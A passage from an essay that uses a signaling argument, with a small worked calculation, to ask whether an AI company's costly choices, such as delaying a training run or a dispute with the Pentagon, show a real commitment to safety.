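That assumes no careless company has decided to imitate a careful one. Suppose one careless company in ten thinks a reputation for being careful is worth the expense, and makes these choices as often as a careful company does. The ratio for five choices then falls to 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵), or about 7.8, and further choices can never raise it above 10. To rule out imitators, outsiders need to see a choice that would cost an imitator more than the reputation is worth. The Pentagon dispute comes closer to being such a choice than the training delay does.

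Using a company's sacrifices as evidence also requires counting the times it chose not to make them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its choices in ways outsiders can't easily see. A list of sacrifices compiled by the company would leave out the times it didn't do the right thing and could include choices it was forced to make.

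In January, Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start the delayed run. If it starts on time, outsiders won't know whether it finished the work or had waited as long as it was willing to. A further delay would be stronger evidence of its commitment to safety, particularly if a rival had just released a better model and Anthropic's shares were falling.
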